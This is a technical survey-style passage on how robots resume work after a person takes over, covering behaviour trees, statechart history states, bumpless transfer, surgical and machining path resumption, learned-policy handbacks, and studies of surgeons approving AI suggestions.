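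Re-testing can be wasteful, so designers sometimes switch it off by using nodes with memory. A sequence with memory does not return to a child that has succeeded until the whole sequence succeeds or fails. In the box tree, this matters if the call for help is inside the sequence, as a fallback for a failed grasp of B, and returns "running" while the person works. The sequence is then still unfinished at the handback, so it does not check A again. The checks for B and C succeed, and the robot closes the lid without A in the box. If the failed grasp had instead made the whole sequence fail, its memory would have been cleared and the next pass would have started with A.

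Colledanchise and Ögren advise using nodes with memory only where no unexpected event will undo finished work. Their example is a production line on which the staff make sure nothing changes. Someone who takes over from a robot can easily undo finished work, so a node with memory should not span a takeover.

The same node name can mean different things in different sources. In Colledanchise and Ögren's book, a plain sequence starts again from its first child on every tick. In the set of nodes that *A formal implementation of Behavior Trees to act in robotics* (2025) translates into a language for checking programs, "Sequence" returns to the child that was running, and the version that starts from the beginning is called "ReactiveSequence". If somebody copies a tree from the book into that set and keeps the node names, a robot that would have put A back could ship the box without it.

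A state machine can also re-test the world. In *Comparison between Behavior Trees and Finite State Machines*, Iovino, Förster and colleagues (2024) added a "selector" state that the machine enters whenever an action fails. There the robot inspects itself and its surroundings, then enters whichever state fits. In simulated tests where a robot had to fetch and deliver a cube, it behaved much the same with the selector as with a behaviour tree. A state machine with a fixed sequence of steps succeeded only if every action did, and after a failure somebody had to reset the task. The restart therefore depends on the tests and not on the tree notation, although behaviour trees and state machines differ in how much work they take to extend.

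### History states: returning to the remembered step

David Harel introduced statecharts in 1987 as a notation for state machines in which one state can contain others. A packing program might have a state called "packing" that contains the five steps. When a person takes over, the program leaves "packing". A history state is an entry point that returns the program to whichever inner state was active when it last left "packing". Plain history restores only the state one level down, while deep history restores the innermost state, such as "lowering the gripper" within "put in B".

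In the box run, the history state returns the program to "put in B", although the person has already packed B. Deep history can be worse because it skips the beginning of the step, where a program often looks for the object.

Returning to the remembered step works when the person has left the task as it was. *Shutter, the Robot Photographer* (Lew, Thompson and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot arm that photographs passers-by and stops moving if somebody reaches towards it. Once the hand is gone, the interaction should continue where it broke off. The state machine needed a record of the interrupted state and a transition back to it, as a history state provides. The behaviour tree needed neither, because the halt only blocked the ticks, and when it cleared they reached the same place again.

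The methods differ even in simple cases. The table gives the robot's next action after it has failed to grasp B and a person has taken over. It assumes that the tree with memory has kept its memory during the takeover.

| What the person did | Triangle table | Behaviour tree | Tree with memory | History state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed nothing | Puts in B | Puts in B | Puts in B | Puts in B |
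| Put in B | Puts in C | Puts in C | Puts in C | Reaches for B |
| Put in B and shut the lid | Plans again, reopens the lid | Reopens the lid | Reopens the lid | Reaches for B |
| Put in B and C, knocked A out | Plans again, puts in A | Puts in A | Closes the lid | Reaches for B |

A designer can make a history state safer by adding a test before the remembered step and sending the program elsewhere if the test fails. With enough of these tests, the design becomes a selector.

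### The sliding-autonomy experiments at Carnegie Mellon

Few experiments measure whole tasks with takeovers and handbacks in the middle. *Coordinated Multiagent Teams and Sliding Autonomy for Large-Scale Assembly* (Sellner, Heger and colleagues, 2006) reports one. Three robots assembled a square frame from four beams and four connectors. One carried the cameras, a crane held each connector still, and a third robot pushed the beams in. The connectors stood on casters to roughly imitate weightlessness, and rolled away unless the crane braced them. In "sliding autonomy", control of single tasks can move between the robots and a remote operator during the work.

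As in the NASA system, the software splits nearly every task into an action part and a monitoring part, and either the person or the machine can do each part. When the camera robot lost sight of a marker, the operator could steer the camera while the software checked for the marker, because a person cannot easily tell when the software has detected it. When inserting a beam, the software could move the beam while the person checked whether it was in. The final gap between beam and connector was about as small as the error in the camera measurements, so a person watching the video could often judge this better.

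The team compared four modes: the robots worked alone, the operator controlled everything, the operator helped only when the robots asked, or the operator could also step in at any time. In the ask-only mode, the operator did another task with the screen off and reacted to sound cues. The team had wanted to use newcomers, but newcomers were still three times slower than experts after 14 hours of training, so two members of the project did the trials. Each attempted a single side of the square 12 times under full manual control, 16 times in the ask-only mode and 20 times in the mode with free intervention, in random order. The robots also did 24 runs alone, for a total of 120.

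The robots alone completed 18 of 24 runs (75%). Full manual control averaged 96%, equivalent to 23 of 24, but took 729 to 911 seconds per side, compared with 437 to 492 seconds for the other three modes. Success generally rose with human involvement, though one operator did no better in the ask-only mode than the robots did alone. Sellner and colleagues noted that this mode helps only when the robots can detect that they are in trouble. The times exclude failed runs, and both operators were experts who had helped build the system, so their results are weak evidence about other operators.

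These results show that a team of robots and an operator can trade control in the middle of a task and keep most of the speed of autonomous work, but not how well the team can restart from an unexpected state. When the operator braced a connector, the camera robot detected this and the other robots continued. But if the operator undid earlier work, did extra tasks or rearranged the plan, the robots lost coordination. The software had a fixed order of tasks and no planner. The researchers listed planning from whatever state the operator left as future work, and described how to proceed after a handback as an open research question.

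The software chose who should make the next attempt at a task by comparing expected times. In simplified notation, if the robots have failed *i* times and the person *j* times, the expected time when the robots try next is

*R*(*i*, *j*) = *p*·*s* + (1 − *p*)·(*f* + *T*(*i* + 1, *j*)),

where *p* is the robots' chance of success, *s* and *f* are the average times of a successful and a failed attempt, and *T* is the expected time for the rest. *T* is the smaller of *R* and the matching figure for the person, *H*. All these values come from earlier runs.

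Suppose the robots succeed 60% of the time, taking 100 seconds when they succeed and 150 when they fail, while the person always finishes in 120. If the robots try first and the person takes over after a failure, the expected time *R* is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × (150 + 120) = 168 seconds. This is longer than 120 seconds, so the software gives the task to the person.

If the person tries to hand the task back, the software repeats the comparison, gets nearly the same figures and returns the task at once. Sellner and colleagues listed this as a weakness because an operator had no effective way to refuse a task. They were considering letting the operator force the robots to make the next attempt.

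In a second experiment, on the operator's side of the takeover, 32 people watched recordings of failed insertions and tried to identify which of seven errors had occurred. They answered fastest after 5 to 10 seconds of replay with one camera view and a simple drawing of the beam and connector, but most accurately with 20 seconds of replay or extra camera views. Accuracy also matters for the handback, because a person who misjudges the problem is likely to leave the work in a state the robots are not prepared for.

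### How restarts go wrong, and the signs

A restart can only respond to facts that the program tests. None of the six kernels mentions a screwdriver, so if the person leaves one in a fully packed box, kernel 5 holds and the robot closes the lid on it. The designer can add "nothing else is in the box" to the goal, and since no step supplies that fact, the formula carries it back into every kernel. Undetected side effects often become apparent when the first actions after a handback fail more often than the same actions at other times, or when an object is not where the record places it. The record can also give an earlier warning. If a fact that the person could have changed was last recorded before the takeover, nobody has checked it since.

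Repeated steps are easier to find, because the log shows the same step completed before and after the handback. Other possible signs are a gripper closing on nothing or a tool meeting resistance too soon. Shutting a lid that is already shut does no harm, but a second dose of glue or a second drilled hole may ruin the work. A robot may repeat a step because it returns to the one it remembers, or because a single action covers too much. In an example from Colledanchise and Ögren, a robot picks up, assembles and places an object, but the object slips from its gripper after assembly. If the three parts are one action, the robot tries to assemble the object again. If each part has its own test, the robot can pick the object up and go straight to placing it.

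With a false "done", no step fails, and the robot reports success with C under the bench because it took an empty table to mean a full box. The beam insertions at Carnegie Mellon carried the same risk, so the software could leave the final judgement to a person. It is suspicious when a task ends within moments of the handback although the person has not claimed to have finished it, or when the final check relies on inference instead of direct observation. Weighing the box would catch a missing object that the camera cannot. Learned policies such as those that ignored undone work have no explicit list of goal facts to test, and their designers often have to rely on whether the state looks familiar.

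A loop shows up as two alternating actions, or as a fact in the record that keeps changing back. Some loops occur without a person's involvement. Iovino and colleagues give the example of a tree that tests "robot at the delivery point" before "cube in hand". The robot drives to the delivery point without the cube, then turns to fetch it. As soon as it moves away, the first test fails and sends it back, and this repeats indefinitely unless the number of ticks is limited. The box tree would also open and close the lid forever if it tested for a shut lid before it tested for the objects.

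Person and machine can also undo each other's work. In one of Iovino and colleagues' experiments, the tree stayed active after the robot had delivered the cube, so if an operator then moved the cube to another table, the robot would fetch it again. They present this as an advantage, and it is one if the cube moved by accident. But if the operator wanted it on the other table, the operator and the robot will keep moving it back and forth. Someone who takes a cracked A out of the box on purpose will also see the robot put it back. These deliberate changes leave the same state as an accident would, so a better camera could not tell the difference. The signs of such a conflict are repeated takeovers at the same step and a person who reverses the robot's first action after each handback.

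A program that checks only the current state cannot end such a loop, because it does not count its attempts. Colledanchise and Ögren describe a node that returns failure once its child has failed a set number of times. A designer could add a similar limit for steps that succeed but are later undone. When the robot reaches the limit, it should stop in a holding state and ask the person for help. The person then needs a way to enter "A is cracked", so that the record lists A as unusable and the robot asks for a spare.

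## Returning control of motion without a jolt

Even if the box robot correctly chooses to put A back, its arm may lurch before it starts. Many controllers store a command, such as a target position, and drive the motors according to the difference between that command and the sensor readings. While the person works, the arm moves, but the stored command may not change. Suppose the arm behaves like a spring that pulls towards its target with 1,000 newtons per metre, and the person has left it 10 centimetres from the old target. When the robot takes back control, the arm pulls with 100 newtons, about the weight of 10 kilograms, towards the old target, which is unrelated to A.

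### Bumpless transfer

In process control, the cure for this problem is called bumpless transfer. *Integral Windup and Bumpless Transfer*, a set of university course notes, defines it as a change to the standard control algorithm that avoids sudden jumps in output when control switches from manual to automatic. A proportional-integral controller computes its output as

*u* = *K*·*e* + *I*,

where *e* is the error (the set point, or target, minus the measured value), *K* is a fixed gain, and *I* is a running total that grows while the error is positive and shrinks while it is negative. Take a steam valve that heats a tank, with *u* as its opening in per cent. A person has opened the valve to 62, and the tank is still 3 degrees too cold. With *K* = 2, the first term contributes 6, so *I* must be 56 if the controller is to carry on from 62.

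If *I* is still at 40 from before the takeover, the output drops from 62 to 46, and the valve partly closes although the tank needs more heat. If the running total gains 0.1 per second for each degree of error, it needs 53 seconds at a steady error of 3 degrees to recover the missing 16 points, and the tank cools in the meantime. Letting the total run on while the person is in control causes a jump in the opposite direction. After two minutes at the same rate, *I* would have risen from 40 to 76, and the output would jump to 82.

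To avoid a jolt, the controller can work out *I* backwards, as *u* − *K*·*e*, while the person is in control. Rockwell Automation's *Anti-reset Windup and Bumpless Transfer From Manual To Auto (PID)* describes an industrial controller that does this automatically. It gets the person's output from the operator's screen, or from a "tieback", a signal from a hand station that bypasses the controller. Simulation software from MathWorks has a similar "tracking mode", which must be on during manual control. Without an integral term, the Rockwell controller adjusts a bias instead. The bias stays fixed after the handback, which preserves the person's setting, whereas an integral term keeps changing to correct the error.

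The controller can also compute only the change in its output. In the course notes' version,

*u*ₖ = *u*ₖ₋₁ + *K*·(*e*ₖ − *e*ₖ₋₁) + *K*ᵢ·δ*t*·*e*ₖ,

where *K*ᵢ sets the speed of the integral action and δ*t* is the time between steps. If *u*ₖ₋₁ is the person's 62 and the error stays at 3, the output one second later is 62.3. No running total can go stale here, but the controller has to start from the valve's real position and not from its own last command.

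The output can still move after a bumpless transfer. ISA Interchange, a blog for automation engineers, describes two uses of the term. In the first, the set point matches the measured value at the switch, so the output moves only when a new error arises. In the second, an error may already exist, and the integral action starts to change the output from its current value. The first would leave the tank 3 degrees colder than the old target until somebody raised the set point, which suits a person who wanted it cooler. The second would start to warm the tank immediately, which suits a person who was only holding the valve until the controller came back.

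### Returning a bone cutter to its path

For a robot arm, the stored quantity to match is the tool's pose, meaning its position and orientation. *PAKT* (2026), a method for teaching robots by guiding them, resets the arm's reference pose to the measured one when the person takes hold, and sets the reference's velocity and higher derivatives to zero. According to the paper, this reduces the jump but does not guarantee a limit on the worst-case force. Contact with a surface is likely to be one difficulty, because a spring-like arm presses on a surface by having its target beneath it. Moving the target to the measured position suddenly releases that pressure.

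Matching the pose only keeps the arm still at the switch. If the machine was following a path, it also has to move the tool back to that path from wherever the person left it. *Surgical Manipulator and Method for Resuming Semi-Autonomous Tool Path Position* (Bowling, Roessler and Beer, 2019), a patent held by the medical-device company Stryker, describes this for an arm that shapes bone with a rotating cutter called a bur. A surgeon may interrupt the programmed cut because soft tissue or another instrument has moved into the way, or may remove the bulk of the bone by hand first and leave the precise finishing cut to the machine.

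During manual work, the surgeon pushes on the instrument and a sensor measures the forces. The software simulates how a rigid body would move under those forces and updates the stored pose command to match, so the command follows the surgeon's hand. When the surgeon releases the manual switch, the commanded velocity falls to zero, typically within 250 milliseconds, and the arm holds its pose. The software also logs every volume of tissue to which it has applied the bur.

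1. The software recomputes the path from the log, so that it covers only the remaining tissue. The path may therefore have a new starting point.
2. The surgeon moves the bur by hand to a target region near that starting point, within 2 centimetres in some versions and 1 centimetre in others, with a screen as a guide.
3. The surgeon presses a trigger and keeps it pressed. The software adds a segment through free space from the bur to the start of the path. The feed rate (the speed along the path) is zero, so the arm stays where it is.
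4. The software checks that the bur is inside the target region. If it isn't, a message appears, and the surgeon has to release the trigger and reposition the bur. From further away, the free-space segment would be more likely to cross a protected boundary or tissue that should stay.
5. The bur starts to turn, and the software takes the instrument's present orientation as the one to maintain.
6. The surgeon presses a button to raise the feed rate from zero, in steps of 25, 40, 70 and 100 per cent. The bur crosses the gap and begins to cut.

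Releasing the trigger returns the arm to manual mode, and the next start repeats the whole sequence. If the surgeon pulls the instrument away but forgets to release the trigger, the force sensor registers an unusually strong pull. The software then stops the bur, gradually reduces the force along the path to zero and switches to manual mode.

The patent's abstract describes a simpler return, in which the arm moves the tool back to its earlier target position on the path. If the surgeon has already cut the next 3 centimetres by hand, the bur would then travel through 3 centimetres of empty space, which the recomputed path would skip. A later patent, *Systems and methods for controlling movement of a surgical tool* (2023), claims both approaches, with a transition path to the last known point and a milling path that covers only uncut areas. The log in the Stryker patent would miss bone that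 the surgeon removed with a separate instrument, though this would probably only waste movement. Neither patent reports trials, so they don't show how smooth the return is in practice.

### Choosing where a machine tool rejoins its path

In milling, where the operator chooses to rejoin the path directly affects the finished part. A milling program consists of blocks, each usually one movement of the tool. According to *Path traversing behavior*, a page of a Siemens programming manual on ManualsLib, an operator may stop in the middle of a block because the tool has broken or to check a measurement. The manual's repositioning command can return the tool to the interruption point, a set distance before that point, or the start or end of the block. *DISPR sign* (2011), another page of the same manual, adds the nearest point on the path.

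Suppose a block cuts a straight line 100 millimetres long. The tool breaks and the machine stops at 60 millimetres. The operator fits a new tool and leaves it beside the 45-millimetre mark.

| Choice | Tool rejoins at | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|
| Interruption point | 60 mm | The operator only paused to measure the part |
| 6 mm before the interruption point | 54 mm | The tool broke shortly before the machine stopped |
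| Start of the block | 0 mm | Nobody knows where the tool broke |
| End of the block | 100 mm | Somebody has finished this cut by hand |
| Nearest point | 45 mm | The operator has put the tool where cutting should resume |

This restart design includes a few predefined branches, because the control calculates the approach from wherever the tool is but takes the rejoining point from a fixed list. A programmer can choose the point in advance in the routine that runs after an interruption. In the manual's example, a sensor detects that the tool is nearing a clamp, a routine steers around the clamp, and the tool rejoins the path on the far side. If the control uses the nearest point, the operator can choose it at the machine by moving the tool with the direction keys, so the position in which the operator leaves the tool determines where it rejoins the path.

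Moving a machine back to its path can be as risky as choosing where it should return. In Beckhoff's *Restart to the contour after block search*, the operator can return the axes to their programmed positions by hand or with a separate program, or the control can do so automatically, in a straight line at rapid speed. The automatic move would be dangerous if a clamp stood between the tool and the path. Bowling and colleagues' surgical arm, by contrast, starts from a feed rate of zero and no more than 2 centimetres from its destination.

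Siemens' *"Repositioning" mode ("repos")* (1990) describes a control that recorded how far the operator had moved the tool from the path. The operator then drove the tool back with the direction keys, while the control blocked movement in the opposite direction or past the starting position. After a tool change, this worked only if the new tool had the same dimensions. Otherwise the stored distance would put the cutting edge in the wrong place, and a longer tool could cut too deep.

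### Gesture jumps in learned robots

When a robot runs a learned policy, people often take over to correct it, and developers then train the policy on the corrections. The operator may control a robot hand by wearing a glove, and software translates the operator's hand shape into joint angles for the robot. Suppose the robot is holding a drill with one finger bent to 70 degrees, and the operator takes over with the same finger bent to 10. If the software copies the operator's hand directly, the robot's finger straightens to 10 degrees and the drill may fall.

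*How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) avoids this by using only the change in the operator's hand since the switch:

robot command = robot's angle at the switch + (operator's angle now − operator's angle at the switch).

At the switch the bracket is zero, so the command is 70 degrees. When the operator bends their finger from 10 to 25 degrees, the robot's finger moves to 85. This is the same principle as setting *I* to 56 for the steam valve. The drawback is that an offset remains afterwards, so if the operator straightens their finger completely, from 10 degrees to 0, the robot's finger is still bent at 60.

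*ROVE* (2026), which trains a humanoid robot on human interventions, cites *Hand-in-the-Loop* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) as showing that takeover mismatch can cause "abrupt gesture jumps and post-intervention degradation". *Hand-in-the-Loop* compares direct copying with several relative methods, including the subtraction formula above, on a robot with two arms and two 21-joint hands. Its own method transfers changes in fingertip position and discourages finger collisions.

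In the first experiment, the robot held a drill or a bread clip while an operator took over three times in each of ten trials. Direct copying frequently made the hand drop the tool or release the drill's trigger, while the team's method kept the grasp stable nearly every time. On the bread clip, the average jump in the hand's joint commands was 0.0438 with direct copying, 0.00623 with the subtraction formula and 0.000068 with the team's method, which is 99.8% lower than with direct copying. Direct copying caused a smaller jump on the drill, 0.0275, but it still disturbed the trigger finger. The harm also depends on what the hand is doing, so a designer can't judge it from the size of the jump alone.

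In a second experiment, operators began already in control, so that the jump could not affect the results.

| Method | Time to move small parts | Repeated grasps in 10 trials | Drill trigger pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct copying | 52.9 s | 8 | 10 of 10 |
| Subtraction formula | 56.7 s | 9 | 8 of 10 |
| Li and colleagues' method | 42.8 s | 1 | 8 of 10 |

Direct copying worked best for the trigger. Li and colleagues attribute this to their method's finger mapping, which differs slightly from direct copying, so operators sometimes needed a moment to adapt. Two operators did all the trials, and the team was testing its own method.

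The study supports what *ROVE* reports about jumps, and a dropped drill is degradation. But the slower work and repeated grasps come from the second experiment, which excluded the jump. They reflect how well each method translated the operator's hand throughout the intervention, so they don't show how the mismatch at takeover affected later performance.

*ROVE* reports that even skilled operators hesitated, pulled a hand back or spent time adapting after a takeover. This happened although the team paused the policy, had the operator copy the robot's pose as closely as possible, and filtered the commands at the switch. A policy trained to imitate all the interventions did worse on both tasks than one trained only on demonstrations. In a whiteboard-wiping test of the team's own training method, success fell from 65% to 50% when the training labels treated this adjustment period as part of the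 recovery. With 20 trials per setting, that is a drop from 13 successes to 10, which could easily be due to chance.

These measurements all concern the takeover, so they are only indirect evidence about the handback. In *ROVE*, the operator finishes the task, so the policy never gets control back during that run. Li and colleagues' operators did give control back between interventions, but the reported jumps are from when a person took over.

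For a handback, the subtraction formula also has to change so that the offset fades. A person can see that the robot's finger is more bent than their own and compensate, but a policy that outputs target positions learned them without an offset, so a permanent offset of 3 centimetres could make it miss by that much. Fading out that offset over half a second adds an average of 6 centimetres per second to the arm's movement. Li and colleagues' arm control already works in a similar way when person and policy steer together, where the operator's contribution decays to zero once their wrist is still, so no lasting offset builds up.

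Learned policies often compute several movements ahead, and these queued movements are another stored command. *HELP* deletes them at the takeover. Any still queued at the handback would be based on images taken before the person intervened, so the robot should discard them then, as I3L does.

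## Building predefined branches for a person to choose from

With predefined branches, the designer does most of the reasoning months before the person hands control back. To write good branches, the designer therefore has to anticipate what the person will find, and the machine still has to check that the chosen branch fits the situation.

### A menu for the box robot

A branch point belongs just before an action that nobody can undo, and only where the machine can wait. The packing robot needs one at the handback, after a person has dealt with the failed grasp of B. If the lid is glued, the robot needs another before it applies the glue, because the glue would otherwise set while the person decides.

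The earlier menu offered "try B again", "go on to C", "close the lid" and "stop". From these labels, the person has to guess what happens afterwards, such as whether "go on to C" also closes the lid. A better entry describes everything the robot will do until it next stops, and the designer writes beside it the conditions that must hold for those actions to work.

| Entry | What it assumes | Who can check |
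|---|---|---|
| Put in B and C, then close the lid | A in the box, B and C on the table, lid open | Camera |
| Put in C, then close the lid | A and B in the box, C on the table, lid open | Camera |
| Put A back, then close the lid | B and C in the box, A on the table and undamaged, lid open | Camera, but only the person for damage |
| Close the lid | A, B and C in the box and nothing else, lid open | Camera, unless something lies underneath |
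| None of these | The arm can stay still | Robot |
| (No answer) | The arm can stay still | Robot |

Every entry except the last two also assumes an empty gripper and nobody within reach of the arm. Designers can compute most of the middle column from the kernels of the triangle table. An entry that resumes the plan at a given step assumes that step's kernel. An entry that begins with a repair assumes whatever the repair needs, plus any parts of the next kernel that the repair does not supply.

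The robot can check each option's assumptions before it shows the menu. It is safer to keep an option that fails the check visible, with a note, than to hide it, because the robot may be wrong. Suppose B and C are packed and the robot detects A on the table, so only "put A back" passes. If the camera has mistaken a spare part for A and the real A lies under B, the right choice is "close the lid", and hiding that option would prevent the person from choosing it. With a note such as "no A detected in the box", the person can correct either their own view or the robot's.

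Choosing "None of these" returns control to the person and keeps the robot still. The robot should also store a picture and a few words about what was wrong, which the designer can use to write the next entry. If nobody answers, the robot should do whatever requires the fewest assumptions, which here means waiting with a light on. It must never default to an action that the designer decided needs a person's consent, such as closing the lid.

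After the person chooses, the robot should take a new picture and retest the assumptions immediately before it moves. The person may have pressed "close the lid" and then reached in to straighten C. If a test fails, the robot goes back to the menu and shows which assumption failed.

The number of routes through a task grows quickly if each menu entry has its own ending. Three branch points in a row with four entries each give 4³ = 64 routes. If every entry leads back to a state that already exists in the program, and the robot checks that state's conditions on arrival, the designer has 12 transitions to test instead of 64 routes. The two surgical systems below keep their programs small in this way.

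### Spoken orders to a robotic assistant

In robot-assisted removal of the prostate, the main surgeon steers instruments from a console while an assistant surgeon stands by the patient with two more. The EU-funded SARAS project built robot arms to do the assistant's job. One of the arms' tasks is to grasp the catheter, a tube that the main surgeon has pulled out through the cut, and keep it under tension.

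*A supervisory controller for semi-autonomous surgical interventions* (Falezza, Piccinelli and colleagues, 2020) describes a state machine with ten states for grasping and pulling a catheter. The arm moves to a safe position, waits until the camera recognises the catheter, follows it, approaches the grasping position and waits there. It then opens its gripper, reaches for the catheter, closes the gripper, pulls, and opens the gripper again. Programs called observers turn measurements from the arm and camera into triggers, such as "catheter recognised" or "tool open". Three triggers handle problems, firing when the camera has lost the catheter, the target is out of reach, or the surgeon has given a reset command.

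The surgeon has very few options here. Apart from the reset, the surgeon influences the program by pulling the catheter up to the correct position, and the arm then starts its grasp. The team showed the sequence working on a realistic anatomical model.

The successor, described in *Modelling of Surgical Procedures using Statecharts for Semi-Autonomous Robotic Surgery* by Falezza, Piccinelli and colleagues, gave the surgeon more to choose from. It controlled two arms through three phases of the operation, using a restricted form of Harel's statecharts. The program has three levels: phases, actions within a phase, and single movements within an action. The whole procedure uses only four kinds of movement: holding still, moving, rotating the tool, and opening or closing it. The table shows what the surgeon can do with the left arm, which handles the catheter.

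| Left arm | Surgeon | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Waits in a safe position | Says "left arm grasp the catheter" | The arm looks for the catheter, then follows it at 3.5 cm |
| Follows the catheter | Pulls it up and holds it still | The arm starts the grasp |
| Moves to the grasping point | Says "left arm close the instrument" | The gripper closes without waiting for the exact position |
| Has closed the gripper and tugged | Pulls slightly on the catheter | If the arm feels enough force, it goes on to pull |
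| Has closed the gripper and tugged | Says "left arm retry" | The grasp begins again from its first movement |
| Holds the catheter under tension | Says "pull more" or "pull less" | The arm moves towards or away from its furthest pulling point |
| Is pulling | Says "left arm stop" | The arm holds where it is |

The grasp combines a person's choice with a machine's check. The surgeon orders the grasp, but the arm doesn't start pulling as soon as its gripper closes. It first backs off slightly and measures the force, and if the force is below a threshold, it waits for the surgeon to pull. This keeps the arm from treating a gripper that closed beside the catheter as a successful grasp. "Close the lid" needs the same kind of re-check after the person presses the button.

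The surgeon signals some choices by moving the catheter instead of speaking. An observer measures the catheter's speed, and if the speed rises above one threshold and falls below another within a short window, the program treats the pull as finished. In one recorded run, this happened between 28.01 and 28.61 seconds. The surgeon needs no free hand or extra command, but moving the catheter quickly and then pausing for another reason gives the same signal. The arm therefore begins the grasp with an extra movement towards the catheter, which shows the surgeon that the program has gone on to the next action.

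The spoken menu has its own weaknesses. It has 16 commands, six for the left arm and ten for the right, and only some of them work at any given moment. "Right arm release" ends the pressing if the right arm is pressing the bladder down, but restarts the approach if the arm has tried to cut a suture thread and missed. A surgeon who has lost track of the program's state could trigger a movement they did not intend.

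Falezza and colleagues describe a related design problem. The program checks for triggers from the top level down and stops at the first match. If the same trigger appears at two levels, the lower transition never fires, even though the diagram shows it. They recommend keeping the events separate, so that the upper levels respond to the surroundings and the lowest level responds only to the robot's own condition.

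A transition at an upper level also resets everything beneath it, so the program never resumes halfway through a movement. This avoids the problem with the history state, which made the box robot go back to reaching for a B that was already packed.

The statechart has no branches for surgical complications, which people are meant to handle manually. Three surgeons, each with about twenty minutes of training, made 38 runs of single phases on a silicone and foam model. The trial shows that surgeons can learn the commands quickly, but it is too limited to show which commands they would regret using on a living patient.

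### Approving every cut

The program for the kidney robot in *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* has a branch point before each action that can't be undone. Its fifteen states run from recording the arms' home positions to retracting the tools. A depth camera photographs the kidney, a neural network infers where the tumour lies beneath the visible surface, and the program plans a cut and shows it on a screen to a human supervisor. If the supervisor approves, the robot cuts. If not, the program returns to the camera-positioning state, then takes a new picture and makes a new plan. It also returns to that state after each cut.

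The menu is the same for the plan of the initial cut around the tumour and for the plan of each deeper cut beneath it. The supervisor can also end the cutting by confirming that the tumour is out.

The state machine needs a person's permission about ten times per tumour, although learned policies can now do parts of an operation by themselves. The team says it avoided end-to-end learning, in which one trained program goes directly from camera images to movements, because such programs cannot guarantee that the next state will be safe. The successful ones rely on detecting and correcting their mistakes. That does not work for a cut into a tumour, because often nobody can see the mistake until a pathologist examines the tissue hours or days later, and by then cancer cells may have spread.

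The argument is a sound reason to stop before every cut, but it doesn't settle who or what should write the plan. The robot already relies on a trained network to locate the tumour, and a learned policy that proposed a cut and waited for approval would answer the team's objection, which is to programs that act first and correct later.

The robot removed eight tumours from hydrogel kidneys modelled on four patients. It made 77 cuts, none of which went into a tumour. The supervisors ordered a new plan 20 times. Each approved plan led to one cut, so they rejected about one plan in five (20 of 97). One operation had eight rejections, and two others had none. The usual cause was that the system failed to separate the kidney correctly from its background in the camera image, so the inferred anatomy on the screen visibly differed from the kidney on the table.

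Supervisors could therefore catch visible errors. An error of a few millimetres in the depth of a hidden tumour would be harder to catch, because the plan on the screen would still look plausible. The target was a 6-millimetre layer of healthy tissue around the tumour, but the layer averaged 2.2 millimetres at its thinnest point. The approvals did not prevent this, and the new picture before each cut probably contributed at least as much to the result as the approvals did.

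Four other operations support this. In these, the robot photographed the kidney once and then assumed that the tumour moved rigidly with the suction gripper holding it. All four failed. In three the robot cut into the tumour, and the supervisor halted the fourth because the cutting tool came too close to the gripper. These operations also had a supervisor, but rejecting a plan and ordering a new one would have been pointless without a new picture.

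Stopping the robot during a cut is a much weaker safeguard than refusing the plan. The tool moves at 2 millimetres per second, so it crosses a 6-millimetre margin in 3 seconds. The supervisor has to see the problem, decide and act within that time, a limit that doesn't apply before the cut.

Three times, the suction gripper lost its hold on a small tumour. The state machine had no branch for this, so a person reattached the gripper by hand and the program continued. The hydrogel does not bleed. Bleeding in a patient would require new branches, and the supervisor would no longer have unlimited time because waiting could cause harm.

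### How well people choose

All of this assumes that the person chooses well. Morais, Godbole and colleagues tested this in a two-phase controlled experiment, published in *Surgical Endoscopy* and summarised in *The surgeon in the loop* (2026), an item in STITCHES, a newsletter for surgeons. Nineteen surgeons viewed 20 still frames from robotic gallbladder removals, overlaid with suggestions for where to cut, which they could accept or reject. The suggestions were mock-ups, not the output of a working AI system. The surgeons accepted 43 of 71 wrong suggestions (60.6%) and 76.9% of the correct ones. Overall, 65.4% of their decisions were correct.

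These figures imply that the surgeons saw about 231 suggestions, of which about 160 were correct. Someone who accepted every suggestion without looking would have been right about 69% of the time. The surgeons were right slightly less often, although accepting everything would have let through every dangerous cut.

The gap between 76.9% and 60.6% determines how much an approval is worth. Suppose one suggestion in ten is wrong. Among the approved ones, the share of wrong suggestions is

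0.1 × 0.606 / (0.1 × 0.606 + 0.9 × 0.769) ≈ 0.08.

At these rates, approval would reduce errors from 10% of all suggestions to 8% of approved ones, but the surgeons would reject nearly a quarter of the good suggestions.

It is uncertain how far this applies to an operating theatre, because the surgeons couldn't move or probe a still frame and a wrong answer harmed nobody. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared studies of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. Nine of the studies found the bias and four did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task. The three that gave experts a realistic task found much weaker evidence of bias, and all four studies that found no bias also used experts on tasks from their own field. The surgeons were experts doing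 something close to their usual work, but without its consequences, so 61% may well be too high for a real operation.

But experts do not always resist wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 breast X-rays with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among the inexperienced ones. The task was close to the radiologists' daily work, but the suggestions were wrong far more often than would be acceptable in a commercial product.

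Suggestions also help when they are good. In *Artificial intelligence–based anatomical recognition improves surgeon decision-making during robotic gastrectomy*, surgeons chose cutting lines on images from stomach operations, with and without software that marked the anatomy, and three experts rated the lines. The odds of an unsafe line were a quarter as high with the software as without it. This is consistent with the gallbladder experiment. People tend to follow what is on the screen, so the results depend on the quality of what it shows, and having a person choose corrects the machine less than its designers might hope.

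A designer can estimate whether a branch point is worth having. Let *q* be the chance that the machine's suggestion is wrong, *h* the chance that the person rejects a wrong one, and *f* the chance that they reject a right one. If catching an error saves time *L*, a needless rejection costs *d* and the question itself costs *c*, the average gain from asking is

*q*·*h*·*L* − (1 − *q*)·*f*·*d* − *c*.

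For the surgeons, *h* = 0.394 and *f* = 0.231. Suppose an error wastes an hour, a needless rejection wastes a minute and a question takes ten seconds. If 5% of suggestions are wrong, each question saves about 48 seconds on average. If only 1% are wrong, each question loses about 10 seconds, and the designer should either drop it or find a way to raise *h*. If an error could injure someone, *L* is so large that asking even a poor reviewer is worth the delay.

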